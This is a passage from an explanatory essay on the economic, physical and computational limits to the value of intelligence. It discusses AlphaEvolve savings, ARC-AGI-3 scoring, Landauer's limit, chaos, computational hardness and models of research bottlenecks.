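The gap between 23% and 1% implies that the improved code took up only about 5% of the training time. A 1% saving is still worth a lot to a company with computing bills as large as Google's.

A year later, Google DeepMind's update, *AlphaEvolve* (2026), reports that the system took two days to find better rules for what to keep in fast memory, work that had previously taken people months. It also reduced the extra data that Google's Spanner database writes for each request by 20%. FM Logistic improved its routing by 10.4% over solutions it had already heavily optimised, saving more than 15,000 kilometres a year. If the 10.4% refers to distance, those routes totalled only about 144,000 kilometres, so the saving is large as a percentage but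 far smaller in kilometres than UPS's.

These figures come from Google and its customers, and they are gross savings because the announcements don't give the cost of running AlphaEvolve. The system makes a great many failed attempts, but each one costs little because a computer can test it automatically, and this saves engineers' time, which is much more expensive. In July 2026 Google made AlphaEvolve available to all its cloud customers. According to *We're rolling out AlphaEvolve widely to solve Google Cloud customers' hardest problems* (Beyer, 2026), the customer provides the algorithm to improve. A customer who starts with a poor algorithm will see a larger improvement.

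### Counting actions in ARC-AGI-3

In March 2026, the ARC Prize Foundation released ARC-AGI-3, a test of AI systems made up of visual games on a 64-by-64 grid. *Schema* (2026) explains that players have to discover the rules and the objective by playing. According to the foundation's paper, *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), the test counts every action players take the first time they play a game, whether to explore it or to carry out a plan. Players save actions mostly by making fewer failed attempts.

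*VISTA* (2026) gives the official formula for each completed level:

level score = min(1.15, (*h* / *a*)²)

Here *a* is the number of actions the system took, and *h* is the upper-median number among people who completed the level on their first try at the game. A system that needs twice as many actions as the human baseline scores 25%, and one that needs ten times as many scores 1%. Unfinished levels score zero. Later levels count for more, with weights of 1, 2 and 3 in a three-level game. A system that completes only the first two of these levels, using twice the human number of actions on each, scores (1 × 25% + 2 × 25%)/6 = 12.5%.

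Scores have risen fast. The best leading model scored about 0.5% when the test came out, according to the foundation's revised paper. In July, the foundation's *Claude Opus 5* (2026) reported a score of 30.16% for Claude Opus 5. In September, its *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* (2026) reported 62.7% for GPT-6 Astra with the foundation's standard harness, the software that connects a model to the games. If Astra finished every level and was equally inefficient on each, 62.7% would mean it used about 26% more actions than the human baseline. Astra scored 99.9% on the same day with a different harness, which used OpenAI's own features for managing what the model keeps in view. The foundation uses the 62.7% score to compare Astra with other models.

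Neither score measures all the resources an agent uses. *Transforming Integer Grids to Spatial Intuition* (2026) points out that the scoring doesn't penalize reasoning time or internal computation, so a system could improve its score by thinking for an hour to avoid one wasted move. *ARC Prize 2025* (2026) treats using few actions as a sign of efficient learning. That is reasonable where each action is expensive, as in a laboratory experiment, but AlphaEvolve shows that an agent can save money by making many cheap attempts. *Beyond Answers, Traces, and Efficiency* (2026) adds that matching human efficiency isn't by itself a standard of good reasoning.

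### The physical minimum

Physics sets an exchange rate between information and energy. In 1929 the physicist Leo Szilard imagined an engine consisting of a single gas molecule in a box:

1. Slide a partition into the middle of the box.
2. Find out which side the molecule is on, which takes one bit of information.
3. Attach a weight so that the molecule lifts it by pushing the partition towards the empty side. The molecule draws the energy for this from the heat of its surroundings.
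4. Remove the partition and start again.

Each cycle produces at most *kT* ln 2 of work, where *T* is the temperature and *k* is Boltzmann's constant, which converts temperature into energy. At room temperature this is about 2.9 × 10⁻²¹ joules. Less reliable information allows less work. For example, a sensor that is right 80% of the time provides 0.28 bits, so the average work per cycle is at most 28% of this maximum.

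The engine seems to turn heat into work with no other effect, which the second law of thermodynamics forbids. Rolf Landauer, a physicist at IBM, supplied most of the explanation in 1961, when he argued that erasing one bit releases at least *kT* ln 2 of heat. His colleague Charles Bennett pointed out in 1982 that the engine must erase its record of where the molecule was before it can repeat the cycle. Erasing the record takes at least as much work as the engine gained. In 2012 Antoine Bérut and colleagues measured the heat from erasing a bit stored in the position of a microscopic bead, and found that it approached Landauer's limit when they erased the bit slowly.

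The limit applies only to erasing information, so a computer that never discarded information could in principle use less energy if it ran slowly enough. In *The Nature of Self-Improving Artificial Intelligence*, Omohundro (2007) includes such reversible computation in what a drive towards efficiency would lead to.

Existing brains and chips operate far above Landauer's limit, the minimum energy needed to erase a bit. Simon Laughlin and two colleagues estimated in 1998, from measurements of a blowfly's eye, that passing one bit across a synapse uses about 10,000 molecules of ATP, the cell's fuel, or roughly 300,000 times that minimum. For chips, Takahashi and Hayashi (2026), in *Thermodynamic Limits of Physical Intelligence*, assume 2.5 × 10¹¹ arithmetic operations per joule when they estimate the energy used to train some small language models. At Landauer's limit, the energy for one operation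 would erase about 1.4 billion bits. Even if an operation had to erase 1,000 bits, the chip would be using over a million times the minimum.

The human brain runs on about 20 watts. In 2020 the philosopher Joe Carlsmith estimated that 10¹⁵ operations per second would probably be enough to match what it does, though he thought figures 100 times lower or higher were also plausible. By his central estimate, the brain uses about 200 times less energy per operation than those chips. His lower and higher figures give 2 and 20,000 times less.

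Engineering limits will probably matter sooner than Landauer's limit. Anson Ho and two colleagues estimated in 2023 that conventional chip technology could become about 200 times more efficient, but it would still use far more energy than the physical minimum.

### Bits per joule

Takahashi and Hayashi propose two measures of how efficiently an agent uses energy: the information it acquires about the structure of its environment per joule, and its control over the environment per joule. An agent that can reliably bring about any of eight distinguishable results has three bits of control. If the agent has to reuse its memory, Landauer's limit caps learning at about 3.5 × 10²⁰ bits per joule at room temperature.

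One worked example compares two language models, one with 410 million parameters and one with a billion. The larger model compresses text better, saving about 0.45 bits per token, or 450 million bits over a billion tokens. Training it took about 4.4 billion more joules, so over those tokens it saved about 0.1 bits for each extra joule.

The example shows how much the result depends on conventions, as Takahashi and Hayashi acknowledge. Testing the same models on a trillion tokens would have given about 100 bits per joule. The result also depends on where the system's boundary is drawn. They prove that an agent supplied with blank memory can acquire information while using almost no energy, because the energy needed to blank the memory was spent outside the boundary. They therefore recommend using the measures only to compare systems under identical conditions.

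*Intelligence as Useful Structure* (Djordjevic, 2026) objects that such measures count information whether or not it helps the agent. It proposes counting only information that helps the agent predict or control things that matter to its survival or goals. In the paper's example, each observation contains one bit that determines the right action and one irrelevant bit. Three agents train on eight observations. The first learns the relevant bit, the second memorises both, and the third stores only the irrelevant one.

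| Agent | Bits stored | Useful bits | Bits erased in training | Useful bits per bit erased |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Learns the rule | 1 | 1 | 16 | 0.063 |
| Memorises everything | 2 | 1 | 24 | 0.042 |
| Stores the irrelevant bit | 1 | 0 | 16 | 0 |

The first two agents choose equally well in training, but only the first still chooses well in every new environment that adds more irrelevant detail. The numbers of erasures are assumptions about how each agent works, so the example illustrates the definition but doesn't test it. Djordjevic's filter fixes a real problem, the same one that made the 55% test worthless to the investing company even though the test carried some information. But someone must specify the agent's goals before measuring anything. Because his ratio measures learning, a trained system that has stopped learning scores zero however capable it is, so he measures capability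 separately.

### What intelligence costs

The human brain makes up about 2% of the body's weight and uses about 20% of its energy at rest. It runs on 20 watts, or roughly 410 kilocalories a day. The share is much higher in children. Christopher Kuzawa and colleagues estimated in 2014 that at around the age of five, the brain's energy use equals about two thirds of what the whole body uses at rest. Thinking hard usually adds less than 5% to the brain's consumption. A person therefore uses almost all of this energy whether or not they are thinking hard, and hard thinking mainly takes extra time.

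Species differ in many ways besides brain size, so comparing them can't easily show the drawbacks of a larger brain. In an experiment reported in 2013, Alexander Kotrschal and colleagues bred guppies for larger or smaller brains relative to their bodies. After two generations, the groups' brain sizes differed by about 9%. Females with larger brains were better at learning to tell two symbols from four in order to get food, though males showed no difference. The larger-brained fish also had smaller guts, by about 20% in males and 8% in females, and produced about 19% fewer young in their first brood.

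The biologists Susan Healy and Candy Rowe questioned whether one learning task was enough to show that the fish were more intelligent. The evidence for the drawbacks of larger brains is stronger than the evidence for the benefit. But a clever fish has little to gain in a laboratory tank. When Kotrschal's group put their guppies in artificial streams with a predator in 2015, the larger-brained females survived about 13% better than the smaller-brained ones. The males again showed no difference.

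After a sea squirt settles on a rock, it digests part of its brain. It no longer faces the decisions that made this part worth the energy it used. The adult keeps a simpler nervous system, which is enough for filtering food from the water.

### Price per token and cost per task

Developers usually charge for language models by the token, but customers want completed tasks. If a customer can recognise a failure and try again,

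cost per completed task = (price per token × tokens per attempt + cost of checking) / success rate

Suppose a cheap model costs $2 per million tokens, uses 200,000 tokens per attempt and succeeds 20% of the time. A better model costs $10 per million, uses 60,000 tokens per attempt and succeeds 80% of the time. On average, a completed task costs $2.00 with the cheap model and $0.75 with the better one. If checking each attempt also takes $1 of someone's time, the costs rise to $7 and $2. But on an easy task that both models nearly always complete in 2,000 tokens, the cheap model costs about a fifth as much.

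Epoch AI's *LLM inference prices have fallen rapidly but unequally across tasks* (2025) found that the price of getting a fixed level of performance from a language model had fallen by a factor of 9 to 900 per year, depending on the task and the level. But newer models tend to use more tokens because they reason before answering, so a customer who always wants the best model may not pay less.

The ARC Prize Foundation measures the cost of each task directly. In December 2025 it reported that GPT-5.2 Pro had scored 90.5% on the first version of its test at $11.64 per task. A year earlier, a preview of OpenAI's o3 had scored 88% at an estimated $4,500 per task. Cost per task can also fall without a change in token prices, as it did when Yin and Feng's simulated agent read less of a project before editing it.

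### When more intelligence pays for itself

The rules for when to stop thinking about one choice have a counterpart for the capacity to think. An increase in intelligence pays for itself over some period if

*n* × (*g* + *s* − *t*) > *F*

- *n* is the number of decisions it will affect.
- *g* is the average gain in plan value per decision.
- *s* is the average saving in execution cost.
- *t* is the extra cost of thinking about each decision, which is negative if thinking becomes cheaper.
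- *F* is the cost of acquiring the extra intelligence and maintaining it over the period.

The sea squirt's *n* falls almost to zero once the animal settles, but the upkeep in *F* continues. For the guppies, *g* was larger in a stream with a predator than in a safe tank. A language model with a high price per token can be worthwhile on hard tasks, where *g* and *s* are large, and a waste of money on easy ones.

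ORION nearly failed this test because of *F*. UPS first estimated that one person would need 17 days to prepare each route, largely by correcting maps, which made the project hard to justify. Better methods reduced the time to six days. If a day's work costs $400, preparing a route costs $2,400 instead of $6,800. Annual savings of $350 million across 55,000 routes come to about $6,400 per route, so UPS would recover the cost of preparation in four and a half months instead of almost 13, even with the same route-finding method.

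An investment that passes this test may still not be the best one available, because the balance principle applies to spending on intelligence too.

### Why saving can lead to using more

In 1865 the economist William Stanley Jevons observed that Britain's use of coal had grown as its steam engines became more efficient. Efficiency makes each unit of output cheaper, so people buy more, and the extra demand offsets some of the saving. Economists call this the rebound effect. If demand grows enough, total use of the resource rises.

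Suppose a company buys 1,000 computer analyses a month, and a better algorithm halves the computation and price of each. The number it buys after that depends on the price elasticity of demand, which is roughly the percentage by which demand rises when the price falls by 1%.

| Price elasticity | Analyses bought | Total computation compared with before |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1,000 | 50% |
| 0.5 | 1,414 | 71% |
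| 1 | 2,000 | 100% |
| 1.5 | 2,828 | 141% |

If efficiency improves by a factor *G* and the elasticity is *e*, total use changes by a factor of *G*^(*e* − 1), so it rises when *e* is above 1. Most energy-saving measures don't raise total use. Kenneth Gillingham and two colleagues concluded in a 2016 review that the rebound probably cancels about 20% to 40% of the saving.

Demand for computing may be more elastic. Google reported in 2025 that the energy used by a typical text request to Gemini had fallen by a factor of 33 in a year, yet its data centres used 27% more electricity in 2024 than in 2023. Efficiency may not have caused the increase, because demand for AI was growing for other reasons and the data centres do much besides run AI.

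An agent that uses more after becoming more efficient may still benefit. The company that buys 2,828 analyses could have kept buying 1,000 and halved its spending, so it presumably values the extra ones more than their price. The rebound is a problem mainly when the added use harms others, as with pollution, or when the agent's goal was to use less.

The same thing happens with thought. A one-minute check was worthwhile for the driver choosing between the motorway and the back road only if she expected a gap of less than nine minutes between them. If the check took six seconds, it would be worthwhile for expected gaps of up to about 19 minutes. She would check on more journeys, though she would probably spend less time checking overall.

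Bostrom expects resources in space to become easier to acquire as technology improves, until a single self-reproducing probe could begin to colonise much of the observable universe. In that extreme case, even an agent that cared only about its home planet could have reason to gather resources from everywhere else, if only to compute slightly better ways of using the planet, because each addition would take so little effort.

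## Limits set by the world

More thinking doesn't always produce a better result, though it makes sense to think more when thinking takes fewer resources. Some events are too sensitive to tiny disturbances for anyone to predict, and some problems would take any computer too long to solve exactly. Many goals also depend on things other than thought, such as waiting for cells to grow in a laboratory.

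### Twelve bounces of a pinball

In a chaotic system, a small error in what an agent knows about the present grows exponentially, so its predictions soon become useless. Jeffrey Heninger of AI Impacts, a group that researches the future of AI, calculated how quickly this happens in a simplified game of pinball. The ball rolls without friction among three disks with a radius of 2 centimetres, set 5 centimetres apart. The player tries to keep it bouncing between them as long as possible.

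Suppose two balls approach a disk on parallel paths, a tiny distance *ε* apart:

1. They hit the disk's curved side at slightly different points. The surface faces in slightly different directions there, and the angle between those directions is at least *ε*/*R*, where *R* is the disk's radius.
2. Bouncing off the disk doubles this difference, so the paths now diverge at an angle of at least 2*ε*/*R*.
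3. By the time the balls have crossed the gap *L* to the next disk, they are at least 2*Lε*/*R* apart.

With *R* = 2 and *L* = 5, the distance between the balls grows at least fivefold with each bounce, so after *N* bounces it is at least 5^*N* × *ε*. If *ε* is 10⁻¹⁰ metres, about the width of an atom, the balls are at least 2.4 centimetres apart after 12 bounces. One could then hit the middle of a disk while the other missed it.

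To predict *N* bounces, a player needs the error to stay below the disk's radius:

5^*N* × *ε* < 2 cm, or *N* < log₅(2 cm / *ε*)

Dividing *ε* by five adds exactly one to the right-hand side, so a fivefold gain in precision adds only one more predictable bounce. A player who knows the starting position to a tenth of a millimetre can predict three bounces. One who knows it a million times more precisely, to the width of an atom, can predict 11. Quantum mechanics prevents the player from going much further, because measuring the ball's position more exactly makes its velocity less certain. Extra computing power doesn't help, because the calculation is simple geometry and the limit is how precisely the player knows the ball's starting state.

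Heninger and Johnson (2023), in *Superintelligence Is Not Omniscience*, conclude that chaotic systems offer diminishing returns to intelligence. Their standard example is the weather, where simulations of the atmosphere more than about ten days ahead do worse than a guess based on the local climate. Short-range forecasts have improved roughly linearly, and Heninger and Johnson suspect this is the result of applying exponentially more computing power to an exponentially harder problem.

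Heninger and Johnson also apply the argument to people. Single neurons and small networks of neurons can behave chaotically, so parts of human behaviour may be unpredictable even to a superintelligence, which would make people harder to manipulate. They acknowledge that nobody knows how far chaos in neurons affects the brain as a whole. Manipulating people doesn't require exact predictions, though. An advertiser who can't predict what any one customer will do can still profit from making a purchase 5% more likely.

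### Control without prediction

Some people are much better at pinball than others, even though the ball's motion is chaotic. Heninger explains that professionals catch the ball with the flippers and aim it at a ramp that scores points and returns it to the flippers. They avoid the parts of the board where they can't predict the ball's path.

An agent that can keep correcting the ball's course also needs much less precision than one that must get everything right at launch. Suppose a device could measure the ball's position to within a millimetre after each bounce and nudge it back on course. The error would grow to about 5 millimetres by the next bounce, and the device would then reduce it to one millimetre again. It could do this indefinitely with a sensor ten million times less precise than one that measures to the width of an atom. It would still need about 2.3 bits per bounce (log₂ 5),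 but it could collect them during the game instead of all at once beforehand.

A reader of Noahpinion observes that the controllers in most machines use simple rules to respond quickly to deviations, without a deep understanding of the system. *Complexity no Bar to AI* quotes a similar remark, usually attributed to John von Neumann, that we will predict the stable processes and control the unstable ones.

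An agent can't control something without a way to intervene, and nobody can steer a hurricane. But an agent can often prepare for events it can neither predict nor control. A casino doesn't know where the roulette ball will land, but it knows the odds and makes money. Heninger and Johnson agree that the statistics of simple chaotic systems are often predictable. In more complicated systems, however, the statistics themselves can change unpredictably.

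Chaos limits particular predictions, but it doesn't show that more intelligent agents would achieve little more than people do. Humans and chimpanzees live with the same chaotic weather, yet humans grow crops and build houses. How much more those agents could achieve depends on how much predictable or controllable structure people have missed, and we can't learn that from the pinball calculation.

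### Problems that are too hard to solve exactly

A travelling salesman wants the shortest route that visits every city on a list once. In the worst case, the known methods that always find it take about twice as long for each extra city. A computer a million times faster could therefore handle only about 20 more cities in the same time. If the work grew with the square of the number of cities, the same computer could handle 1,000 times as many.

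*Complexity no Bar to AI* sets out the pessimistic argument that people draw from problems like this, including Naam in earlier posts:

1. Most tasks that matter to an agent are hard in this sense.
2. An agent can solve such tasks only when they are small, so the best agent can solve only slightly larger ones than its rivals.
3. Solving slightly larger problems brings only slightly greater rewards.
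4. Slightly greater rewards make little difference in the long run.

The essay rejects every step of this argument. Proofs that a problem is hard usually concern finding exact answers in the worst case, which agents rarely need to do. By 2007, researchers had found a route through 1,904,711 cities that was at most 0.05% longer than the shortest possible one. UPS's routing software, ORION, doesn't find the best order for 150 stops either, but it still saves the company hundreds of millions of dollars.

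An agent can also change the problem. A warehouse robot that sees poorly can manage well if someone puts barcodes on the floor. Encryption is a more extreme case, because a computer trying a billion billion keys per second would need about five trillion years, on average, to find a 128-bit key. The essay describes how intelligence agencies avoid this search by stealing keys, exploiting software bugs and intercepting computers in the post.

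The essay's next reply is that complexity theory ignores constant factors, such as better code and specialised chips, which can make one agent thousands of times faster than another. Such speed-ups help less when the difficulty really is exponential, since a thousandfold gain lets the agent add only about ten cities to a travelling salesman problem. They help much more once the agent switches to an approximate method whose running time grows slowly.

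Small advantages can also have large effects. If a shipping company makes a 3% profit on its revenue, cutting its costs by 1.5% raises its profit by almost half. Small advantages add up when a contest is repeated, so a player with a modestly higher Elo rating wins most long matches.

Naam applied the pessimistic argument to AI systems that design their successors. Suppose designing a system of intelligence *N* takes *N*² units of work, where intelligence means the ability to do AI research. A team of intelligence 1 does four units of work and produces a system of intelligence 2. In the same time, this system does eight units of work and produces one of intelligence 2.8, which in turn produces one of 3.4. Each gain is smaller than the last, and intelligence never passes 4.

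The essay answers that Naam holds resources fixed. If each round uses twice as much computing power as the one before, the systems reach 2, 4, 8 and so on. The ceiling of 4 came from holding resources fixed, so whether there is a ceiling in practice depends on how long resources can keep growing.

These replies refute the general argument, but they don't show that every hard problem has an easy workaround. Liu's proofs, for instance, rule out even good approximations for some kinds of decision, at least in the worst case.

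### Five factors that limit intelligence

A bottleneck is an input other than intelligence that limits the result, however much intelligence the agent has. Dario Amodei, in *Machines of Loving Grace* (2024), gives the example of an air force that has run out of planes and gains little by hiring more pilots. Amodei runs the AI company Anthropic, and the essay asks what millions of copies of an AI system smarter than a Nobel Prize winner could achieve. He suggests that we should think about the "marginal returns to intelligence", and he lists five factors that could keep those returns low:

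- The outside world moves at its own speed. Cells and animals grow at a fixed rate, and an experiment that builds on another has to wait for its result.
- Data may be missing. Particle physicists have plenty of theories but too few measurements to choose between them.
- Some systems are chaotic or too complex to untangle.
- Humans impose constraints, such as laws, habits and the rules for clinical trials.
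- Physical laws set absolute limits, including the speed of light and the minimum energy needed to erase a bit.

When a project depends on slow experiments, choosing them better can save time that faster thinking cannot. Suppose a drug project needs ten experiments in sequence, and each takes two months to run and one month to plan and interpret. The project lasts 30 months. A researcher who could think instantly would still spend 20 months running the experiments, so she would finish only 1.5 times as fast. If she also chose her experiments so well that she needed only five, she would finish in ten months.

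Amodei expects more of this second effect as time passes. An intelligent agent that has to wait for animal experiments today might later learn the same things from cells in a dish. He also thinks progress in biology depends heavily on a few discoveries that better researchers could make ten or more times as often. Biologists had known about CRISPR, part of the immune system of bacteria, since the 1980s, but took another 25 years to realize they could use it to edit genes. The example is suggestive, but hindsight makes missed opportunities easy to spot, and we don't hear about the equally promising ideas that would have led nowhere.

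### Benjamin Jones's model of research

The economist Benjamin Jones (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Research and Development*, turns Amodei's question into a formula. He treats research as a large set of tasks, which people or machines can do. At any given stage of a field's development, the rate of progress is proportional to an average of the tasks' outputs:

progress ∝ (average of *r*(*j*)^*θ*)^(1/*θ*)

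Here *r*(*j*) is the output of task *j*. Three quantities determine how much AI helps:

- The task share, *γ*, is the fraction of tasks that machines do. Machines include microscopes and centrifuges as well as computers.
- Machine productivity, *M*, measures how good machines are at those tasks on average.
- Complementarity, *θ*, controls how much the weakest tasks hold back the rest. The lower it is, the stronger the bottlenecks.

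Suppose two tasks each have an output of 1, and the output of one rises to 100. If *θ* is 1, the formula gives the ordinary average, which rises to 50.5. If *θ* is 0, it gives the geometric mean, which rises to 10. If *θ* is −1, it gives the harmonic mean, which rises only to 1.98 and would stay below 2 however much the improved task produced.

A laboratory in the model has a fixed budget and divides it between people and machines to make progress as fast as possible. Labour accounts for about two thirds of research spending in the United States and other rich countries, so Jones usually assumes that the other third goes on machine tasks. With *θ* at −1, making machines infinitely productive at the tasks they already do speeds up progress by a factor of

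1 / (2/3)² = 2.25

The calculation squares the fraction because the improvement helps in two ways. Each task can be treated as a stage of a project, and a stage takes less time when its output is higher. If the laboratory divides its budget optimally, machine tasks take up a third of the time as well as a third of the money. If those tasks become instant, the project goes 1.5 times as fast. This also frees a third of the budget for the remaining tasks, which speeds them up by another factor of 1.5.

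Most of this gain comes from the first increases in machine productivity. Machines ten times as productive raise the rate of progress by a factor of 1.68, and machines 100 times as productive raise it by a factor of 2.04. Further increases in productivity can add at most 0.21 to that factor.

Even a maximum speed-up of 2.25 is probably too high, because a superintelligence would not make a particle accelerator or a laboratory building infinitely productive. If AI covers only half of the machine tasks, five sixths of spending goes to tasks it doesn't improve, and the maximum falls to 1/(5/6)² = 1.44.

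### Taking over more tasks

AI can raise the ceiling by taking over work that people do now. With harmonic averaging, the ceiling is 1/*u*², where *u* is the share of original spending that went to tasks AI doesn't improve. The middle column of the table assumes, as Jones does, that every machine task becomes infinitely productive. The last column applies the same formula when AI improves only half of those tasks.

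| Share of human research tasks that superintelligence takes over | Maximum speed-up | Maximum if AI improves only half of the machine tasks |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 2.25 | 1.44 |
| 25% | 4 | 2.25 |
| 50% | 9 | 4 |
| 90% | 225 | 18 |
| 100% | No limit | 36 |

Halving the share of tasks left to people quadruples the figures in the middle column. This is why Jones concludes that the range of tasks AI can do matters more than how well it does them. He counts AI as transformative if it makes progress ten times as fast. With *θ* at −1, this is impossible until AI takes over roughly half of human research tasks. If it takes over 60% of them, machines have to become about 100 times as productive as they are now, and if it takes over 80%, only about ten times.

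The last column shows that the equipment matters too. The ceiling may be very high in pure mathematics or software design, where nearly all the work is thinking. In drug development or particle physics, instruments and experiments could keep it low even if human researchers had nothing left to do.

These figures describe the first effect of better AI. Studies of economic growth and computer chips suggest that discoveries become harder to make as a field advances, which would make the long-run gain smaller. Jones also describes a "double bottleneck", in which slower fields limit how much fast progress in one field can raise living standards.

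But even a low ceiling can allow large gains over time. If annual productivity growth rose by 44%, from 1.8% to 2.6%, output per person after 150 years would be about 47 times today's level instead of about 15 times.

### How strong are the bottlenecks?

The results depend heavily on *θ*. With *θ* at −0.5, superintelligence on 90% of human tasks could speed up research by a factor of 3,375 instead of 225. With *θ* at −2, the maximum would be 58. If *θ* were zero or higher, there would be no limit to the speedup, even if AI did only the machine tasks it does today.

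Jones's most direct evidence comes from a 2019 study he wrote with Mohammad Ahmadpoor. They estimated *θ* separately for hundreds of scientific and technological fields and found that it was negative in all of them, with a median of about −1. They based these estimates on how research results varied with the people on a team, so applying them to machines assumes that people and machines combine in the same way. It also extrapolates from ordinary differences between researchers to an infinite improvement.

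Jones adds several arguments from experience. Where one mistake ruins a whole project, as when a building collapses, *θ* can't be above zero. In computing, under Amdahl's law, a system's speed is the harmonic mean of the speeds of its parts, which corresponds to a *θ* of −1. Computers have also reduced some research tasks to almost no work without transforming the fields that rely on them. Jones says the matrix calculation for one large regression would take him a lifetime by hand and takes his computer a minute, yet our understanding of economics hasn't advanced nearly as fast.

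Past inventions like these improved a narrow set of tasks, so they are good evidence that bottlenecks exist but weaker evidence about a system that can do most of a researcher's work.

### Intelligence saturation

Kording and Marinescu (2025), in *(Artificial) Intelligence Saturation and the Future of Work*, apply similar mathematics to the whole economy. They divide it into a physical sector, which acts on the world, and an intelligence sector, which works out how to act well. A school needs teachers and classrooms as well as good teaching materials, and better materials can improve lessons only so far. Total output *Y* depends on physical output *P* and intelligence output *I*:

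*Y* = (*τP*^*ρ* + (1 − *τ*)*I*^*ρ*)^(1/*ρ*)

The weight *τ* sets the importance of the physical sector, and *ρ* plays the same role as Jones's *θ*. Economists usually express *ρ* as an elasticity of substitution, 1/(1 − *ρ*), which measures how easily one input can replace the other. The inputs are substitutes if the elasticity is above 1 and complements if it is below 1, in which case more of one can't make up indefinitely for a shortage of the other.

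The table holds physical output at 1 and gives both sectors equal weight. Kording and Marinescu's baseline elasticity is 0.6.

| Intelligence output | Total output with elasticity 0.6 | Total output with elasticity 2 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| 10 | 2.1 | 4.3 |
| 100 | 2.6 | 30 |
| 1,000 | 2.8 | 266 |
| Unlimited | 2.83 | Unlimited |

Kording and Marinescu call the levelling-off in the middle column "intelligence saturation". They argue that AI researchers and economists disagree about the future largely because they make different assumptions about this elasticity. Nobody has measured it directly, so Kording and Marinescu borrow the figure for how easily capital replaces labour in American manufacturing.

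Their other evidence is inconclusive. Information technology added at most one percentage point to annual economic growth, even while computers were improving exponentially. In a 2024 survey, American workers who used generative AI said it saved them 5.4% of their time, or 1.4% averaged over all workers. Both findings could mean that intelligence is saturating, or that firms adopt new technology slowly. The survey also covered AI systems far weaker than today's.

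Holding physical output fixed is reasonable in the short run because machines improve more slowly than software. Kording and Marinescu cite a fall of about fivefold in the average price of an industrial robot between 1995 and 2025. They estimate that the price of getting AI to do a given task halves roughly every six months, which would produce a fivefold fall in about 14 months. Over decades, however, physical output can grow a great deal.

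### Whether intelligence has an upper limit

In these models, intelligence can grow without limit and only its usefulness levels off. Chollet thinks intelligence itself has a limit. In posts from March 2026, which Noahpinion quotes, he calls it "a conversion ratio, with an optimality bound", and compares improving it to "making the ball rounder" rather than making a tower taller. Once a ball is nearly spherical, further polishing changes little. He thinks the most intelligent people are not quite at the optimum and that machines will also have advantages in speed and memory, but that people can get most of these advantages by using tools.

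The lock with the worn keys shows what such a bound could mean. The observant searcher needs 12.5 attempts on average, and no one could do better with the same evidence. A more observant searcher might notice from the smudges which key people press first, which would leave six possible codes and an average of 3.5 attempts. So the bound applies only to a given set of evidence, and an agent can do better by finding more.

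The dispute goes back at least to 2017, when Chollet published the essay "The impossibility of intelligence explosion" and the Machine Intelligence Research Institute responded with *A reply to Francois Chollet on intelligence explosion*. More recently, Alex Towell's *Intelligence is a Shape, Not a Scalar* agrees with Chollet that intelligence isn't a single quantity like height but calls Chollet's post "mostly wrong".

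In 2026, the economist Noah Smith, who writes Noahpinion, was puzzled that AI had disproved the Jacobian conjecture, an 87-year-old problem in mathematics, while daily life had hardly changed. One explanation is that laws, institutions and other frictions slow change. Another is that people are already close to the best possible performance at many tasks. Smith says the mathematician Terence Tao seems superhuman when he discusses mathematics but would probably sound like any other clever person when choosing a restaurant.

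Smith quotes the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, who attribute such limits to irreducible error, the part of an outcome that nobody could have predicted. They forecast that AI won't do meaningfully better than trained people at predicting events such as elections. Smith also quotes Clifford Sosin, who argues that a better reasoner fills the gaps between known facts but doesn't produce new facts.

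The puzzle about daily life doesn't favour either explanation, since frictions and a limit on intelligence would both leave the world looking much the same. Sosin is right about reasoning in isolation, but an intelligent agent can also choose which facts to collect, as the drug researcher did when she halved the number of experiments she ran.

Smith himself thinks AI could bring large gains even if it never becomes much more intelligent than people:

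- Companies can make more copies of an AI system, although adding agents has diminishing returns of its own.
- AI could learn skills that are spread among thousands of workers and that nobody has written down. He gives the example of the German company Zeiss, whose mirrors are so smooth that on one the size of Germany the highest bump would be a millimetre tall.
- Some regularities in nature may be too complicated for a person to grasp but still regular enough for AI to use. Smith calls them "cloud laws", and thinks human language may follow them.

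He presents these as benefits that don't depend on greater intelligence. But an agent that can use a law no person can grasp makes better choices from the same information, so it is more intelligent in that respect. The disagreement is therefore partly about whether memory and speed count as intelligence, and partly about how much usable structure people have failed to find, which is also uncertain in the case of chaos.

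### Removing the bottlenecks

The main reply to bottleneck models is that intelligence can change what those models treat as fixed. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) argues that advanced AI would speed up robotics until robots could do the physical work, including building more robots. Physical output would then grow alongside intelligence. It predicts that this growth would start gradually, because humans would have to help build the first capable robots.

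Economists disagree about how complete the automation has to be. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) cites Charles Jones and Christopher Tonetti's finding that automation leads to explosive growth only if it removes every "weak link". The paper argues that the last weak link will be checking AI's work, and that even 1% of human oversight would prevent a singularity. That may be right if a singularity means growth without limit, but in Benjamin Jones's middle column, research could still go 22,500 times as fast with 1% of human tasks left to people.

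*Bridging Distant Ideas* (2026) contrasts Jones and Tonetti's model with one by Davidson and colleagues, in which growth can explode despite bottlenecks if automation advances quickly enough. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) finds that growth in AI research slows if the share of tasks that only humans can do shrinks too slowly, because those tasks come to dominate the cost of research. The paper also finds that AI systems have to become cheaper to run as well as more capable, because otherwise the number of automated researchers stays fixed and progress can't keep accelerating.

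Even research done entirely on computers needs more than thought. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) points out that AI laboratories use much of their computing power for experiments. If ideas and experiments are strong complements, a shortage of computing power could hold back a laboratory no matter how many brilliant automated researchers it has.

| Model | Assumption about substitution | What happens as intelligence grows |
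|---|---|---|
| Benjamin Jones | Research tasks are complements, with an elasticity of about 0.5, but AI can replace people in more and more of them | Progress reaches a ceiling, which rises as AI takes over more tasks |
| Kording and Marinescu | Physical and intelligence output are complements, with an elasticity of 0.6 | Output levels off unless physical output also grows |
| Jones and Tonetti | Tasks are complements, with an elasticity below 1 | Growth explodes only if automation removes every weak link |
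| Davidson and colleagues | Bottlenecks remain, but automation keeps advancing | Growth can explode if automation is fast enough |
| *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* | Human-only tasks complement automated ones | Growth slows if the human-only share shrinks too slowly |

None of these models assumes that thought can replace everything else. They differ mostly in what they let change over time, so the most useful evidence would be data on how quickly the share of tasks AI can't do is falling in each field.

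Some waiting will probably remain. Amodei thinks AI might help double the human lifespan within five to ten years of becoming powerful enough, but he notes that we might not know whether it had worked until some time later, because people would first have to live that long.

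## When other agents respond to one's intelligence

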